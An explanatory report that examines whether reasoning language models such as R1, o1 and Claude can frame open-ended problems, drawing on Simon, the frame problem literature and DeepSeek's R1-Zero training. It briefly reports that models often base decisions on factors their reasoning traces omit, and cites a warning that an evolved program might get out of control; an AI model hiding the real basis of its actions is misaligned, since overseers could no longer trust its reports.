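# Whether reasoning language models can handle open-ended situations or only problems already formulated for them

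## Reasoning models and the frame of a problem

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long intermediate text before it answers. The best-known examples are OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude with extended thinking. In the intermediate text, these models plan, abandon a failed approach and return to an earlier point to try another (backtracking), and fix errors that nobody has pointed out (self-correction). They have become very good at mathematics and programming this way. Critics reply that all of this happens within problems that somebody else has formulated. Most situations outside an exam don't come already formulated, and a person has to work out what is wanted, what matters, what can be done and what would count as success. The subject here is whether reasoning models can do that too.

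### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, "lamb" gets one of the highest probabilities after "Mary had a little". Software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes generation as nothing more than this loop. The model cannot delete a token it has written, so it can correct a mistake only by adding more text.

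An intermediate text can help because each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a partial result, once written, is available to every later step. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is the same kind of text as the answer. *What is reasoning* shows that in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, only a few marker tokens separate the trace from the answer, and a parser sends the marked part to a separate stream. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that the markers contribute nothing to the reasoning itself, and that "reasoning" is a technical label that nobody should take to mean reasoning as people do it.

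Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, print a short trace that R1 wrote for a school question, which asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The trace restates the question, reaches 2 + 1 = 3, and then rereads the wording three times to check that "half that much" refers to the blue fiber before answering 3. Across 400 traces from four kinds of task, they found a regular order: a statement of the problem, a long first attempt ending in an interim answer, some number of reconsiderations, and a final decision. The statement of the problem was about the same length for every kind of task, while the reconsiderations varied a great deal. This is only suggestive evidence about how R1 defines problems, because all 400 tasks were already posed as questions and left little to define.

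Developers get these long traces by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a verifiable reward, which is based on an automatic check such as a matching answer or a passed test. Raschka describes this reward as 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper, made the method famous. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout but put no constraint on the reasoning. As training went on, the traces grew longer, and the model checked its work more and tried more alternative solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to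 77.9%. Training probably favoured checking because attempts that included a check ended in the right answer more often.

DeepSeek credited the result to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. It also reported that scaling up the method "remains an open challenge" for tasks such as writing, where a dependable reward is difficult to build. So the training that produced the long traces used problems that already had a test of success. Critics base their suspicion on this, although a habit a model learns on one sort of problem may well carry over to another.

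Extended thinking lets a trained model produce a longer trace. Anthropic introduced the feature in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let developers set a "thinking budget" in tokens. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) stressed that the feature gives the same model more time rather than switching to a different one. It also reported that accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling gave roughly the same gain. However, Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem had its own best range of trace lengths, and that R1's accuracy fell when traces ran beyond it.

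Anthropic also reported in the same announcement that models very often make decisions based on factors that their traces do not mention. Claude users now see at most a summary of the trace. A model's actions are therefore better evidence than its trace of whether it has understood a situation.

Reasoning models are recent. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that it averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, against 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. R1 followed in January 2025 with its traces open to inspection. By mid-2026, Raschka was writing that most current language models are effectively reasoning models. OpenAI's current developer guide gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem, and the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, rejects requests to turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's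 guide *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects such requests, and a general effort setting has replaced the token budget on recent models. Disputes about reasoning models therefore now concern the leading models in general.

### The four parts of a frame

The critics say reasoning models lack whatever turns a situation into a problem. This can be called a frame, and it has four parts: the goal, the facts that matter, the actions available and the test of success.

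Suppose the owner of a bakery tells a new manager, "Sales are down, do something." Nobody could solve that as stated, because "sales" might mean takings, profit or the number of customers, and the owner hasn't said what date they are down from. The manager asks, and learns that takings are a tenth below last spring's and that the owner is mostly afraid of losing the regulars. Her provisional goal is now to win back the customers who have left.

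Next she needs to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. The till records show that the average customer spends as much as before, but the weekly number of customers has dropped from 3,000 to 2,700. The whole loss is on weekdays before nine, when the count fell from 200 a day to 140. In late March the council moved the bus stop from the bakery's door to a corner 300 metres away. The owner had not mentioned the bus stop and had no reason to connect it with the bakery's sales.

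The owner's order did not list any actions either. The manager could cut prices, but that would do little to bring back people who no longer walk past. The manager thinks of a stall at the new stop, and finds out that the council would license one and that the owner would pay somebody to staff it. The manager and the owner then agree that the stall will have worked if it covers its own cost and if shop and stall together serve at least 180 customers before nine on an average weekday in June.

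The rest is arithmetic. If the stall costs £90 a morning and each customer brings in £3 after ingredients, then 3*x* = 90, so the stall needs 30 customers to break even and 40 to meet the target.

Real cases are less orderly than this, because the parts depend on each other. If the till records had shown the same number of customers each spending less, the goal would have changed. Mistakes in the frame are also hard to notice while doing the calculation. A manager who assumed that prices were the problem could have calculated the ideal discount correctly without winning back any customers.

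Taken alone, the last line of the story, "Solve 3*x* = 90", is a school algebra problem. Unlike the earlier part of the story, it comes from a textbook that supplies all four parts of the frame. The goal is the value of *x*. The relevant facts are exactly those in the equation. The actions are the permitted operations on both sides, and the test is whether the two sides agree when *x* is 30. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), a page for college teachers, gives solving for *x* as an example of a well-structured problem. In this report, a problem is well-structured if its frame is complete before solving begins, and ill-structured if the solver must first settle some part of the frame.

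The distinction has a long history in artificial intelligence. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) collected the requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. It must have a definite criterion for testing any solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting state, the goal, the states in between, the moves from one state to another, and any knowledge it may gain along the way. For problems in the outside world, the predicted effects of an action must match what would really happen. All of this must take a practicable amount of computation. The four parts of a frame are a shorter version of this list.

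Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He thought very few problems fully met the requirements for being well structured, and wrote that problems generally become so "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers." He judged even chess well structured only for the length of a single move, because over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. His main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The client supplies some needs and a budget, and the architect draws nearly everything else from memory and reference books as the work goes on. At each moment the architect is working on a fairly well-structured problem, such as the heating, but the problem of designing the whole house is not fully framed until the end.

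Some problems are harder to frame than the design of a house. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argued that problems of social policy are "wicked" because no one can describe them definitively, and because a society with many conflicting values has no undisputed public good to measure a policy against. No solver could frame such a problem to everyone's satisfaction, so we would learn little about a model from its failure to do so. The informative cases lie between fully formulated problems and wicked ones, where a competent person could supply the missing part and others would recognise it as right.

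### Three claims in one question

The claim that reasoning models solve only problems already formulated for them may mean any of three things, and the evidence for or against each is different.

The interpolation claim holds that models solve only problems close to examples in their training data. The worry behind it has some basis. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, point out that the usual training and evaluation reward outcomes and cannot distinguish reasoning from memorisation. They also contrast the models' mastery of very hard tasks, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with failures on simple ones such as multiplication. A correct solution to a problem that is not close to any in the training data would count against the claim. "Close" must be defined before the result comes in,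 or a defender can always find some distantly similar example afterwards. A problem that experts had tried and failed to solve is about the best test available, since no finished solution existed for the model to copy.

The supplied-frame claim allows that models can solve new problems, but only once someone else has supplied the frame. Testing it requires leaving out part of the frame and making sure that neither the prompt nor the harness (the software that passes a model its observations, carries out its actions and keeps its memory) puts it back. If models then repeatedly settle the missing part well enough to get good results on a measure they were not shown, the claim fails for that part. It may still hold for another. For example, a model might pick the bus stop out of a year of council notices but never ask what the owner meant by "sales".

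A defender may object that training supplies frames too, since accounts of struggling shops are common in print and a model could have learned its whole approach to the bakery from them. But Simon's architect also works from memory, and we still credit the architect with designing the house. It seems fairer to credit a model with a frame when it has found a suitable one without a hint and fitted it to the case at hand. A model that copied a standard checklist that leaves out the bus stop would not meet that standard.

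Refuting the interpolation claim doesn't weaken the supplied-frame claim, because a problem can be entirely new and still come with a complete frame. With an unproved mathematical statement, for example, the goal is to prove or refute it, the axioms and known theorems are available, the rules of inference determine which steps are allowed, and a proof checker can check the result. A model may find a proof unlike anything in its training data, but someone else has still told it what to look for and what would count as finding it. In the bakery case, by contrast, the situation is thoroughly familiar but almost none of the frame is given.

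The separation is imperfect. Simon observed that proving a hard theorem may require concepts from outside the space in which the problem was posed, and he regarded a problem that needs such restructuring as ill structured to that extent. A proof that rests on a new concept would therefore be some evidence of a model's ability to identify the facts that matter, which is one part of the frame, but not of its ability to choose a goal or a test of success.

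The in-principle claim, that no system of this kind could ever construct a frame, is by far the boldest. It entails the supplied-frame claim for both present and future models. No number of failures can establish it, because the next model might succeed. Its defenders therefore need an argument about what such systems are, and the main arguments come from philosophy. One clear, repeatable case of a model constructing a frame would refute it.

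Simon made what is in effect an early argument for the other side. He described a system that alternates between solving a small immediate problem and retrieving material from a large memory that changes what the problem is, and he saw no reason to think that building a frame requires a new kind of process. He wrote that the programs of his day lacked a very large long-term memory. Language models arguably have one now, since R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. But Simon had no program that could design a house. He gave a reason to doubt that frame construction is impossible for a machine, and experiments are needed to find out whether present models can do it.

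## The argument that a program cannot supply its own frame

The argument behind the in-principle claim is older than language models. Computer scientists, philosophers, a statistician and a group of biologists and cognitive scientists have contributed to it over more than fifty years. None of them set it out in exactly these steps, and some of them would reject the conclusion, but the premises come from their work:

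1. In an open-ended situation, an agent has to pick out the few facts that matter from a huge number that do not, and it has no time to examine them all.
2. Which facts matter depends on the situation and on the agent's goal, so no fixed list of facts and no general test of relevance is enough.
3. A program works only by following rules.
4. A rule for picking out relevant facts holds in some situations and not in others, so the program needs a second rule for when to use the first, a third for when to use the second, and so on without end.
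5. A program that nevertheless acts must have started from a frame that came from outside it.

Conclusion: no program can supply its own frame.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The weak points are the word "rule" in premises 3 and 4 and the word "outside" in premise 5.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a plan would achieve its goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and dials it. The proof failed because the axioms did not imply that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add that as a separate condition. With *n* possible actions and *m* properties that can change, a programmer might have to write *mn* such conditions.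 For 50 actions and 200 properties, that is 10,000 conditions, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

They called this the frame problem. A "frame" in their sense is a list of properties that the program presumes unchanged unless the description of an action mentions them, which is not the same as the four-part frame of a problem. The presumption saves a lot of writing, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a telephone call. The page may be missing from the phone book, someone may have inked out the number, or the phone system may be out of order. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such mishaps and remarked that anyone could think of as many more as they wished. They suggested letting the program conclude that dialling "normally" works unless it held a statement to the contrary, but warned that this might prove useless.

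*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls the difficulty about unchanged properties the technical or logical frame problem, to distinguish it from a broader philosophical one. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the broader problem as explaining how a system without magical powers responds to what is relevant when relevance varies with context.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring out the battery. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not conclude that the bomb will come out too. Its designers then build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling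 the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant, but its bomb goes off while it is still adding to its list of implications to ignore.

Dennett concluded that an agent in the real world must be "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows". More knowledge would not have saved the robots in his example. He imagined one that knew the correct probability of every effect of pulling the wagon, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on it. The robot would still have to find that number among all the others in time. The warning also applies to language models, because knowing a lot does not guarantee that they will use the right piece of knowledge.

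But Dennett called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", because nobody could explain how people make a midnight snack without reviewing all they know about mayonnaise.

### Why a list of relevant facts is not enough

In 1973 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed storing knowledge in structures he also called frames. Each described a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, and included default assumptions about what one would find there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program with such frames is not itself in any situation. Before it can use the birthday-party frame, it has to recognise that this is a birthday party, which would take another frame, and so on. He took this regress, which is the source of premise 4, as a sign that the whole approach was wrong.

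*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, draws on Martin Heidegger and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that everyday understanding consists of skills and practices that people acquire by growing up in a society. A carpenter using a hammer does not consult a set of facts about hammers. When someone does break a situation down into facts, the choice of facts already reflects a purpose. The brothers therefore expected little from "microworlds", the small artificial domains in which AI programs of around 1970 did well. One famous program followed orders about a simulated table of blocks. Its makers hoped to enlarge such domains and join them together, but business or the theatre makes sense only against a background of human concerns, and the block program had none of that background to build on.

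A statistician had reached a similar point from decision theory. Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, asks the reader to finish making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each of these three acts has one outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten:

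| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

Once the cook knows how likely the egg is to be rotten and how bad each outcome would be, the rest is calculation. Savage called a simplified set of possibilities like this one a small world, which is made from a larger world by ignoring some distinctions. For example, a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, can be in 2^12 = 4,096 states, and the statement "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of them without distinguishing between them. Savage's theory applies only after someone has decided which distinctions to ignore. A person can't avoid that decision by considering everything, because they would have to plan their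 whole life in advance, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage's later followers have applied the theory to all circumstances anyway.

Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing a small world, and he suspected that no complete and sharply defined principles exist. This strongly supports premise 2, because he had good reason to want a formula. But he also observed that everybody has much experience of choosing small worlds and that in practice people agree considerably about how to do it. Because of this agreement, we can often judge whether a machine has chosen well, even though we can't write down how to choose.

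### The modern version, from biology

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, turned these ideas into an argument that agency and cognition are not computation. Borrowing Savage's distinction, they argue that an algorithm always exists in a small world, where every problem is well defined, while an organism lives in a large world, full of ambiguous cues and unfamiliar situations. Before it can reason about anything, the organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one, which they call relevance realization. They hold that every organism does this, including bacteria, and that no algorithm can.

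In their version of the regress, a program treats the choice of relevant facts as an optimisation problem and looks for the best set. To do this, it needs a search space, meaning the range of candidate sets. Choosing the limits of that space is another optimisation problem, which needs its own search space. They argue that even unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without anyone labelling the right answers, works within a frame supplied from outside, though indirectly and implicitly.

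They also argue that nothing can be relevant to a system without goals. An organism has to keep producing and repairing itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. An algorithm has nothing at stake, so in their view it does not face the problem of relevance at all.

### Two meanings of "rule"

Class notes titled *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) give an older form of the regress, from Wittgenstein. A rule for recognising plants will mention features such as leaves, bark, green and oval. To apply it, a person needs rules for recognising those features, and those rules will mention further features. Anyone who recognises a plant must therefore reach some features they recognise without a rule. But if they can recognise green without a rule, perhaps they can recognise a plant without one too.

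So the regress applies to people as much as to programs, and people do recognise plants. Rule-following must therefore rest on something other than more rules. A defender of the in-principle claim must also show that a program cannot have anything of that kind, which is difficult because "rule" can mean two things.

A rule can be a machine instruction, such as "multiply these two numbers", or a guideline about the world, such as "when a shop loses customers, check for changes in transport". Premise 3 is true of instructions, since a running program only carries out instructions. Premise 4 is plausible for guidelines, because a guideline is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies. The premise does not hold for instructions, because the processor carries out the next one without needing another rule for when to do so. The premises also do not establish that a program made of instructions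 has to consult guidelines to find relevant facts. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore both true only if "rule" changes meaning between them, in which case the regress does not follow.

Dennett made the related point that a program may be thoroughly unlike a brain in its smallest operations and still match human thinking at a higher level of description. He thought people who overlooked this would mistakenly think they had good reasons to be sceptical about AI before seeing any evidence.

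### How a program could find what matters

In 1973, Simon proposed a way the regress could stop. In his sketch of a chess program, each item in memory pairs a feature of the board with a move worth considering. When the feature appears, the program retrieves the move without consulting a further rule. The architect he describes works the same way. Thinking about the heating brings to mind the lowest outdoor temperature to plan for, which had not been part of the problem until then.

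Simon also quoted an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords named a few general features, such as speed and armour, and about fourteen departments joined in as the design reached guns, torpedoes, wireless and boats. Requirements that nobody had compared at the start turned out to conflict, and compromises were worked out in round-table meetings. As with the house, nobody had framed the whole problem beforehand. This counts against premise 5's picture of a solver that starts from a finished frame and works inside it.

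Simon's sharpest reply was to critics who said that all the real work lies in formulating a problem. He and Allen Newell had argued that if this were true, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, since the formulation would carry over to the rest. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem. He also acknowledged a gap in his own scheme. He described what retrieval would do and hoped that it would bring up the right things, but if nothing brings a requirement to mind, the design goes ahead without it.

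Learning offers a way to fill that gap without guidelines, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus were among those who pointed to it. They suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn typical responses to typical cases without ever acquiring a theory of physics. If skills rest on whole patterns, they argued, programs built from symbols and rules will miss them. They saw more promise in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, early neural networks that learned from examples. Their criticism was aimed at programs built from symbols and rules, and language models are not built that way. When a language model computes each new token, it gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. Training set the numbers behind these weights, and no programmer wrote a list of what matters at a birthday party. The model also doesn't need to go through the irrelevant facts one by one,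 the way Dennett's last robot did.

*Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, discusses another computational design, by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars. In it, many specialised processes run side by side and compete to have their results shared with the rest, so no central process has to inspect every fact.

Jaeger and colleagues count a neural network running on a computer as an algorithm, and they say relevant things share no general property that an algorithm could look for. They compare relevance to fitness, since no trait makes an organism fit in every environment. But natural selection produces fit organisms without a general definition of fitness, so a process might also find relevant facts without a general definition of relevance. McCarthy and Hayes had earlier written that simulated natural selection might produce an intelligent program,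 but that its makers would not understand it and it might get out of control.

Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Kurt Gödel, who proved that every sufficiently complicated formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. If mathematics cannot be completely formalised, they argue, it should be no surprise that the world cannot be either. This shows only that no finite being can have a complete formal theory of what is relevant in every situation. The bakery manager found the bus stop without such a theory, so a program may not need one either.

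A network that has learned a sense of relevance may still give weight to the wrong things, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Human frames also come from outside

A defender can give up the regress and rely on premise 5 alone, arguing that training determines what a model finds relevant and that people chose the training. But Simon's architect, like everyone else, also relied on what he had learned. The bakery manager got some of her knowledge from evolution and most of the rest from her upbringing and previous jobs, including the fact that people buy bread on the way to work. If a frame doesn't count as one's own when its materials came from elsewhere, then nobody has ever framed a problem. Dennett thought that some knowledge must be innate but that hardly any particular item has to be. He also thought designers could in principle build an "adult" agent that had its knowledge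 from the start, as if it had laboriously learned it.

There are two ways to argue that people are still different. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the manager has goals of her own because she is alive. That may be true, but the goal she had to find was the owner's, and she worked it out by asking questions and looking at till records. Her own mortality had little to do with it. A model with no wishes could still identify what somebody else wants. They also concede that algorithms can "superficially mimic" relevance realization. If an imitation remains an imitation however well it works, then no behaviour can count against the theory. The theory may be worth having about life or consciousness, but it does not help a bakery owner predict whether a model will notice the bus stop.

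Dennett argued that people and programs differ in how they respond when a stereotype fails. He discussed programs that relied on Minsky's structures or similar "scripts" for everyday events. They did well when events went as expected, and even coped with variations their designers had foreseen. When something unforeseen went wrong, they could not recover, and a designer had to add a provision for the new case. He compared them to insects trapped in a fixed routine. People use stereotypes too, but they have a deeper understanding to fall back on, and they devise many of the stereotypes themselves. This objection is much better than the one about being alive, because one can observe whether a system recovers.

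The in-principle claim thus lacks a sound argument. The more modest supplied-frame claim may still be true of present models.

### Making the claim testable

After any success, a critic can say that the training data supplied the frame. In one sense this is always true, because a model's abilities come from its training, so no result could refute it. Simon saw the same difficulty with ill-structured problems, which people usually define by what they lack. He compared them to UFOs, aerial phenomena that known laws do not explain, and wrote that proving such a category empty is extremely difficult or even impossible. If "real" framing means whatever machines have not done yet, each success makes the category smaller but cannot show that it is empty.

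The critic needs a version of the argument that could turn out false. A reasonable one is that training gave the model a ready-made frame for familiar types of situation, and that the model applies it whether or not it fits. Researchers can test this by changing one fact so that the familiar frame no longer fits. Dennett suggested that we already judge intelligence this way, by asking what someone would have done if the turkey had been poisoned or the plate dirty. He also wanted a robot that would be "surprised" to find the beer glass glued to the shelf, since only a system that expected something else could be surprised.

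Suppose the bakery's till records showed the fall in sales beginning in January, while every other document stayed the same, including the council's notice that the bus stop would move in late March. The move could then no longer explain the start of the fall. A model that has only learned to connect lost customers with transport will recommend a stall at the new stop in both cases, while a model that has found the frame for itself will recommend it in the original case and look for another cause in the altered one. A model could pass one such pair by luck, but success on fifty pairs from different trades, with the critic's predictions recorded before anyone runs the model, would be hard to explain away.

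A fair test must also let the model discover the missing part, since nobody could guess without asking that the owner mostly feared losing the regulars. It must also compare the model with a competent person who has the same information. Dennett points out that intelligent people plan how to move a piano, walk through the whole route, and still get stuck on an obstacle they could have foreseen. A model that sometimes misses the bus stop has failed in a distinctively mechanical way only if people in the same position usually find it.

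### Where the predictions differ

If the supplied-frame claim is true, a model's results should fall sharply when the prompt leaves out one part of the frame. Adding a single sentence that restores that part should recover most of the loss, because the model was already able to solve the problem once it was framed. If the claim is false, the omission should lower a model's results no more than it lowers a competent person's. The claim may hold for some of the four parts and not for others, so an experiment has to record which one was missing.

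A model that depends on supplied frames should also make different errors from one that builds its own. Simon noted that people and programs tend to fit new information to the formulations they already have. The first model should therefore err towards the familiar problem that the new one resembles, and give much the same answer whether or not the decisive detail is present. The second will also make mistakes, but its answer should usually change when that detail does.

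Long tasks allow a further test, because evidence that the frame is wrong can appear after work has begun. Suppose the stall opens and loses money, and most people at the new stop turn out to be schoolchildren who have already had breakfast. A manager stuck in her first frame will keep adjusting the price of the rolls, while a better one will ask whether the stall was the right idea. If models need someone else to supply the frame, we would expect them to keep adjusting the price, however skillfully, until a person intervenes.

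The last difference concerns extended thinking. If a model can backtrack only within a given problem, a longer trace should help when the frame is complete but do little when part of it is missing, because the model would still be searching in the wrong place. If it can also revise its reading of the situation, a longer trace should help in both cases. A test should measure whether the model's actions change, regardless of what it writes in its trace.

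## How DeepSeek R1 came to backtrack and correct itself

A model's ability to recover from misreading a situation depends partly on how it learned to backtrack in general. The best-documented case is R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1, because DeepSeek published the method and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples.

### One step of training

DeepSeek started from a base model, which is a language model that has learned only to continue text. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored every answer. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the other answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a formula for an answer's "advantage":

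advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a group has only four answers, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The other cases work the same way:

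| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the model more than one of many successes on an easy question. When every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

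Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the method gives no direct credit to individual steps, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out. A check that caught an error and a useless sentence next to it are rewarded or penalized equally, and training can distinguish them only over a large number of answers. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

### The "aha moment" and what came before it

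DeepSeek counted how often ten words that suggest reconsideration, such as "mistake" and "check", appeared, and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In the best-known example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It had squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

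DeepSeek presented backtracking and self-correction as skills that emerged from the rewards alone. But at training step 8,200 it also raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped then. Some of the late rise in the model's use of "wait" may be due to the higher limit.

The growth in length may also come partly from the training algorithm, GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that GRPO divides an answer's effect on the model by the number of tokens in it. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, each token of the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer during training without any improvement in reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers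 stopped getting steadily longer.

Before any reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's base model already reconsidered its work fairly often when researchers gave it 500 mathematics questions. One answer about Pascal's triangle included the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." This is less surprising given DeepSeek's account of the training data. The text came from web pages and e-books, some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the mathematics and code exposed the model to a lot of written reasoning.

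Kou, Hou and colleagues (*Inherited, Not Invented*, 2026) tracked how often many open models used the word "wait" over the course of training. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. OLMo-3 almost never used the word after the first stage of training. The word's frequency rose to about 4 per 1,000 tokens after a middle stage whose data included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 12.

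The word "wait" usually comes from training text, and reinforcement learning may then make it more frequent. This doesn't settle where self-correction comes from, because a model can check its work without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never used such exclamations. The evidence does show that these exclamations aren't a sign that a model has just discovered reflection.

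People shaped R1's traces more than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces and had annotators rewrite some in a conversational style. It then used a language model to rewrite more in that style and had people check the results. It fine-tuned R1 on these traces before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its design choices and does not indicate humanlike intelligence.

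### Four habits that make the training work

The same training helps some base models much less than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

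Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result (verification), backtracking, setting subgoals, and working back from the target towards the given numbers (backward chaining). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training began.

To find out whether the habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they displayed the habits. When the examples contained no reasoning, or placeholder tokens in its place, Llama stayed at around 30–35%, so producing more text was not enough. Llama could also learn the habits from web pages about mathematics. It caught up with Qwen after further training on pages chosen for these habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts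 and answers.

The advantage formula explains the result. Training can make a habit more common only if it already appears in some successful answers, and Llama backtracked too rarely. When Llama started with all four habits, training increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining.

These were small models playing one game, and a language model counted their habits. Such counts can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues found one that showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% over a training run in which human experts saw them rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. But Llama's improved scores don't depend on a language model's judgment, so the finding that the habits matter is fairly secure.

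The four habits depend on the problem already being formulated. Verification compares a result with a criterion, and backward chaining starts from a known goal. Countdown supplies both the criterion and the goal, along with the numbers and the permitted operations. The useful habits vary even among well-structured problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) replaced backward chaining with enumeration of cases in its analysis because backward chaining was not relevant to its task. A model could have all four habits and still not know what to verify when a bakery owner says that sales are down.

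### New abilities or better odds

If reinforcement learning depends on what the base model already does, it may add no new abilities and only make existing ones more reliable. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%.

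The central study is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), it found that standard training with verifiable rewards often made models more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt. But when both were given many attempts, the trained models solved no more problems than their base models, and sometimes fewer.

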